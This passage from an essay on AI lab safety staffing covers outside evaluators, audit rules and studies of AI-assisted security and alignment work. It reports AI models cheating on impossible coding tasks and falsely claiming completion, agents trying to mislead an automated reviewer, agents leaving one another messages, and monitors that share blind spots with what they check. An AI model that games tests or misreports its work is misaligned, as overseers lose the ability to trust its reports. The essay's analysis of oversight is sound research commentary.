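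OpenAI responded that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also said there had been a breach of trust beyond anything in their letter, but it has not published its evidence. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

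The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. Both sides accept that Wang opened the email, but they disagree about why it happened and how serious it was. In the other two cases, OpenAI hasn't said which messages it objected to. OpenAI could have found a real violation and still have treated these three more harshly than others, because companies sometimes enforce rules more strictly against people who annoy them. Someone both sides trust could examine the evidence without publishing it.

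OpenAI dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* names them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on the same team before moving to reasoning research. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal.

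Safety specialists are especially likely to face this kind of dispute because their work requires contact with outsiders. A payments engineer rarely needs to discuss an unreleased model with a non-profit. Korbak had to discuss a serious incident with a non-profit while following rules that an employer and employee could interpret differently. A written list of what he could share, with a named manager to decide doubtful cases, would have protected both him and OpenAI's secrets.

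The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four groups that signed agreements in November. The researchers also said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that people have any reason to be afraid. Both claims are hard to check because frightened employees usually won't tell a reporter that they are afraid, though an anonymous staff survey would help.

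### When a few people understand an incident

Written reports usually preserve an investigation's conclusions better than the ideas it abandoned. Someone who spent a month reading the logs may remember which records had gaps, and which explanation the team dropped and why. METR and Redwood described their investigation as brief, so they or others may well have further questions. OpenAI can still consult the many employees who took part in the response, but it dismissed the one who had handled METR's technical questions.

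Having several people learn the details of an incident takes little extra effort and helps protect a lab from losing that knowledge. If only one employee fully understands the incident and has a 25 percent chance of leaving within a year, the lab has the same chance of losing what that person knows. If three people understand it, each with a 25 percent chance of leaving for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three leave within the year is below 2 percent. But colleagues who investigate together tend to share frustrations and can leave together, or lose their jobs in a single decision.

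Borrowed engineers can help a lab cope when its safety specialist leaves. The lab could send one to every meeting with outside investigators as the specialist's deputy, and record who worked on what before the engineers all return to their products. It would then at least know whom to ask after the specialist has gone.

### What laws and codes ask of labs

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers staffing in some detail. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

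Under that chapter, a company must decide who is responsible for severe risks at each level. Its board or a similar body oversees these risks, and executives such as the head of research are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive must support and monitor risk management, and must not also be responsible for research or product development. The company must also assign someone to check independently that the whole system works, with support from an internal audit function or equivalent.

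An executive who ran both research and safety could not fill the monitoring role. OpenAI's July 2026 merger doesn't necessarily violate the code, because the company could give that role to someone else. But Jain could hold it only if she counts as a member of top management, which is unclear from OpenAI's description of her job.

The code calls for enough staff, money, information and computing power to match the risk, but sets no minimum number of people. It is more specific about teams that test for severe risks, which should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they test for. It suggests that at least 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. The suggested signs of expertise are a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, or three years of applied work in a relevant field. An engineer on a six-week loan wouldn't meet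 these standards alone, but could work in a team whose other members did.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less demanding about staff. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, describe the internal governance that makes sure people follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require a safety team, name the posts a lab must fill, or set qualifications. A lab could comply using borrowed engineers if its framework described that arrangement and the lab followed it.

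SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with authority over them, about a substantial danger of catastrophe. A permanent evaluator clearly has such a job. A borrowed engineer probably does during the loan, but it is less clear whether she is protected if she reports a danger after returning to her usual team. The protection covers reports to state and federal officials but not to outside evaluators like METR, so it offers little help in a dispute about talking to them.

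Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Auditors can check whether a lab did what it promised, but they rely on employees who can find the records and explain them. If the engineers who rebuilt a sandbox have all gone back to other work, an audit six months later will take longer and probably find less.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also commits them to independent evaluation. These pledges concern outside evaluators, so a lab could fulfill them without hiring more safety specialists of its own.

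Anthropic began giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the decision.

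Only METR has this much freedom. Other evaluators see less, and groups that carry out narrow reviews, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should not own shares in the lab they evaluate. Anthropic set these standards itself and can change them.

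OpenAI's programme, which began a month later, gives outsiders less freedom. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack channels. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

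The approved list matters because a lab may not know which employee has the important information. A manager listing useful contacts might have left out the OpenAI team that saw agents leaving one another messages in May 2026. An assessor who could read the company's chat, or have lunch with any employee willing to talk, would have had a better chance of learning about the messages.

Even with good access, six people can examine only a small part of a company, and Anthropic has more than 800 employees for each of them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objects that banks get teams of inspectors backed by decades of practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that METR's staff will spend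 most of their time just keeping up with the documents. They can still do useful work if they pick a few important decisions and follow each one from the first test to the launch, but they can't replace the lab's own evaluators.

Outside groups also recruit from the same small pool of specialists. OpenAI's agreements include conflict-of-interest rules and a cooling-off period, presumably to stop assessors from being lenient with a company they hope to join. For now the arrangement also depends on the labs' goodwill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will embed evaluators even if other labs don't, but will take the other steps its chief executive proposed in September only if the whole industry does.

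### Internal audit

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI labs divide responsibility for risk among three groups, as banks and other large companies already do. Researchers and engineers form the first line and manage the risks of what they build. Risk and safety specialists form the second line, which advises the first and challenges its decisions. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

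For example, engineers building a coding agent would limit its permissions and test it. Safety specialists would set the standard for those tests and question the results. An auditor might choose five launches from the past year and find out whether the specialists got the time they were promised and what happened each time they objected. The auditor wouldn't need to be the company's best evaluator, because the job would be to check whether the company followed its own rules.

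In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, inform the board more accurately than managers do, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. At OpenAI, an internal auditor could have looked into the employees' warnings about poor monitoring or reviewed the evidence against the three dismissed researchers, though the board would still have had to act on the findings.

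He admits that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can win them over, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice. Many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis, and their auditors didn't prevent it. There is also little direct evidence that the model reduces risk.

Borrowed engineers can do a lot of first-line work, but they are a poor choice for auditing. International auditing standards presume that an auditor isn't objective about work she was responsible for in the previous twelve months. Under that rule, an engineer from the coding agent's team couldn't audit the agent until a year after leaving it, and nearly every loan would be over by then.

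## Whether AI tools let general engineers do specialist work

Most of the problems with borrowed engineers come from gaps in their knowledge. If an AI model can fill those gaps, a lab could move engineers onto safety work for a few weeks and keep far fewer specialists. Researchers have started to test this with programmers, with novices in a biology laboratory and with agents that do alignment research by themselves.

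### What the tools might replace

After the Hugging Face incident, Brockman asked one of OpenAI's publicly available models to assess the security of his personal website. It listed 13 issues in about 15 minutes, including that attackers could forge email from his address and that part of the site's traffic was unencrypted. He then asked the model to fix the problems, which took about an hour. It changed settings through his browser, removed an insecure piece of software and moved the site to a different host. He was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings and wouldn't have known offhand how to choose them. He also writes that models triage almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person gets involved.

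If the tools work this well on a lab's own systems, borrowed engineers lose most of their disadvantages. They could do useful work on their first day, so ramp-up time would matter much less. They could ask a model instead of interrupting a specialist, which would remove much of the delay Brooks described. All 150 of them could consult a model at once, and a model's knowledge doesn't fade between crises as a reserve member's does.

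In the worked example of a lab's costs, if AI tools cut the time that borrowed engineers lose from 60 days to 30, borrowing would be the cheapest choice when crises came less than once every ten years. Without the tools, crises would have to come less than once every forty years. The real change would probably be smaller, because a trained reserve would use the same tools and respond faster too.

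The website example is one anecdote, and an easy case. The site is simple and static, its owner is a very experienced engineer, and he thinks many of the 13 issues were probably harmless on their own. Nobody has reported checking whether the model missed any others. The claim about alerts is OpenAI's account of a product it sells, and it includes how many alerts the models sort but not how many they sort correctly.

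### Trials with programmers

The most encouraging trial was in reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. The AI help raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98 percent, to the experts' level, but the experts gained little. All the participants had some experience in the field, and some of the students had taken courses on malware, so the novices were closer to a good network engineer than to a complete outsider.

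The help was less reliable when participants used it to look for security flaws. The model sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist, which misled even some of the experts. Its answers also got worse on large or unfamiliar code. Basque and colleagues conclude that the tools are good for a quick first look, but interpreting the results still takes expertise. According to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), the default model was GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

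The gains were smaller for writing secure code. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a web application and told them to pay attention to security. A third of them could use no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked each working program for five kinds of fault and gave it a point for each kind it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences could be due to chance, though the gap between the paid version and no AI came close to statistical significance.

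| Fault | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Database commands hidden in user input | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Malicious code inserted into a page | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Forged requests from another website | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Input accepted without proper checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |

*Share of working programs with each fault, from Jost and colleagues.*

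The AI groups did much better at storing passwords, a common task with a standard solution. But nearly everyone, with or without AI, left the application open to forged requests. Perhaps few thought to ask about it. One participant admitted to trusting Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was unsafe.

Developers with more programming experience wrote safer code, which is a point in favour of borrowing a lab's best engineers. Those who reported some security experience did no better than the rest. This is weak evidence against specialists, because for many of these developers the experience was a course or a spare-time project, and only ten had worked for a security company.

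*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a trial in which 44 professional developers wrote security code with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Nobody produced a fully secure program either way, and many didn't realise that theirs was insecure. Targeted questions about security sometimes led Copilot to suggest something safer, but only a few participants considered security when they used it.

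AI tools might be better suited to repairing a known flaw, but there is hardly any evidence yet. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with 60 freelance developers. The researchers expect AI to produce more "fake fixes", which pass the tests the developer can see but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, fake fixes were instead more common without AI (two of 16 repairs, compared with none of 16 with AI), but the pilot was far too small to settle the question.

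Their method would be useful to a lab whatever the trial's result. They detect fake fixes by running tests that neither the developer nor the model has seen beforehand. One specialist could write such tests for a fault that thirty borrowed engineers are repairing, and would then need to check much less of their work by hand.

People may also learn from the tools. In a study reported in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), 58 people looked for fraudulent emails or network intrusions. With a model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions, and some of the improvement remained when they worked alone again. If borrowed engineers learn the same way, they might need less help in their third week than in their first.

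### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some evaluation work requires biology as well as software. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied how much models help people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

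Four people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The researchers had expected far more people to finish, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When they later combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

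The models did seem to help people get started. Participants who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without them. But when a task required DNA sequences, the models often gave wrong ones. Participants with models ordered their materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question.

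Novices gained more on biology tasks they could do at a computer, which are closer to an evaluator's work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a large improvement, but they were still wrong more than four times out of five. A borrowed engineer with the same success rate shouldn't write a lab's pathogen tests alone. Newer models may well do better, but she would still need a way to tell which of their answers to trust.

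### Agents that do alignment research

A model might also do the specialist's work itself, so the engineer only has to start it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten faults in small AI models, including deception, flattering the user and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing their results.

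The researchers measured each fault with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result a method closed. They then combined these results into one score, which was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

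Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers. Five agents running for the full 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

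Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct contest, because the humans had one attempt and couldn't use its score to revise it. The scoring added to this disadvantage, because failing to improve on any one benchmark reduced the whole score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Eight points is much too little to explain the result on deception, but it could matter where the gap was small.

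The researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well, so on tasks like these, a general engineer could perhaps have started the agents and got the same results as an alignment researcher. An earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also found that agents outperformed human researchers, on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

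But specialists had already done much of the work by inventing the benchmarks and publishing the methods the agents started from. On flattery, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on the same approach from the literature. When the researchers removed the literature review in a single test run, the score fell from 29 to 21 percent. Agents working towards only one benchmark produced methods that didn't work elsewhere, so somebody has to choose a varied set of benchmarks. The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

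### Deciding what to test and which risks to accept

In all these studies, someone else had chosen the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes tasks with a clear measure of success from those where even experts' judgement is unreliable. Writing the code for an experiment is usually the first kind of task, while deciding whether the experiment measures honesty, or whether a collection of results shows that a model is safe, is the second.

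In 2026 some of the labs' most serious mistakes involved decisions like these. Anthropic's security effort in April left out tests that other organisations ran, and a model searching Anthropic's own systems for faults would have left them out too. An engineer who asked a model what the plan had missed might get a good answer, but none of these studies tested that. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but the staff on duty misjudged it.

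An engineer who can't judge a model's work also has to trust the model's reports about it. Bowkis and colleagues cite the labs' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. The engineer could catch many such claims by running the code, but it would be much harder to catch a false claim that an experiment shows a model is honest.

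Even when a tool's estimate is correct, someone must still decide how to act on it. Suppose a tool calculates that a model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its sandbox during a test. Whether to run the test depends on what the escape could damage and what the lab would learn, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. Brockman agrees that people should keep making the decisions with the greatest impact. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* asks who at OpenAI now estimates what its models can do, and whether that person can stop a launch.

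### Checkers with the same blind spots

When a lab uses its own models to check its other models, both may have the same faults. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with shared weights, training data and training methods tend to make the same mistakes. Ten studies that all find a new model safe are much weaker evidence than they seem if the agents that ran them all made the same wrong assumption.

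Suppose a lab has three automated checkers, each of which misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If half of each checker's misses are faults the other two also miss, about 5 percent get through, or fifty times as many. A fourth checker based on the same model would hardly help. But an engineer who misses 30 percent of faults, and whose misses are unrelated to the checkers', would cut that 5 percent to 1.5 percent. She can be useful even if she misses far more faults than the models do, as long as she doesn't simply accept their answers.

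Chen and colleagues' study had some of this problem. Its agents and the monitors that looked for cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a method the study reported, but nobody knows how many the monitors missed. The study also had protections that didn't depend on a model's judgement. For example, the operating system kept the agents away from the hidden benchmark.

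Defenders of the tools can reply that nobody proposes to rely on models alone. Brockman wants systems in which several independent controls would have to fail before a catastrophe. He advises companies to introduce automated triage gradually, first testing it on old alerts whose outcomes are known, with a person making every decision. He would let a model close alerts by itself only later, and only when they are narrowly defined false alarms. People have shared biases too, so removing the models wouldn't make a lab's checks independent.

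This is a good reply if the people who remain can tell when a model is wrong and are willing to overrule it. Reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some warnings from its monitors. Security staff who see only the alerts a model passes on will get less practice at recognising the ones it wrongly held back. A lab could have a specialist read a random sample of the alerts its models close, and occasionally plant a real attack among them to see whether anyone notices.
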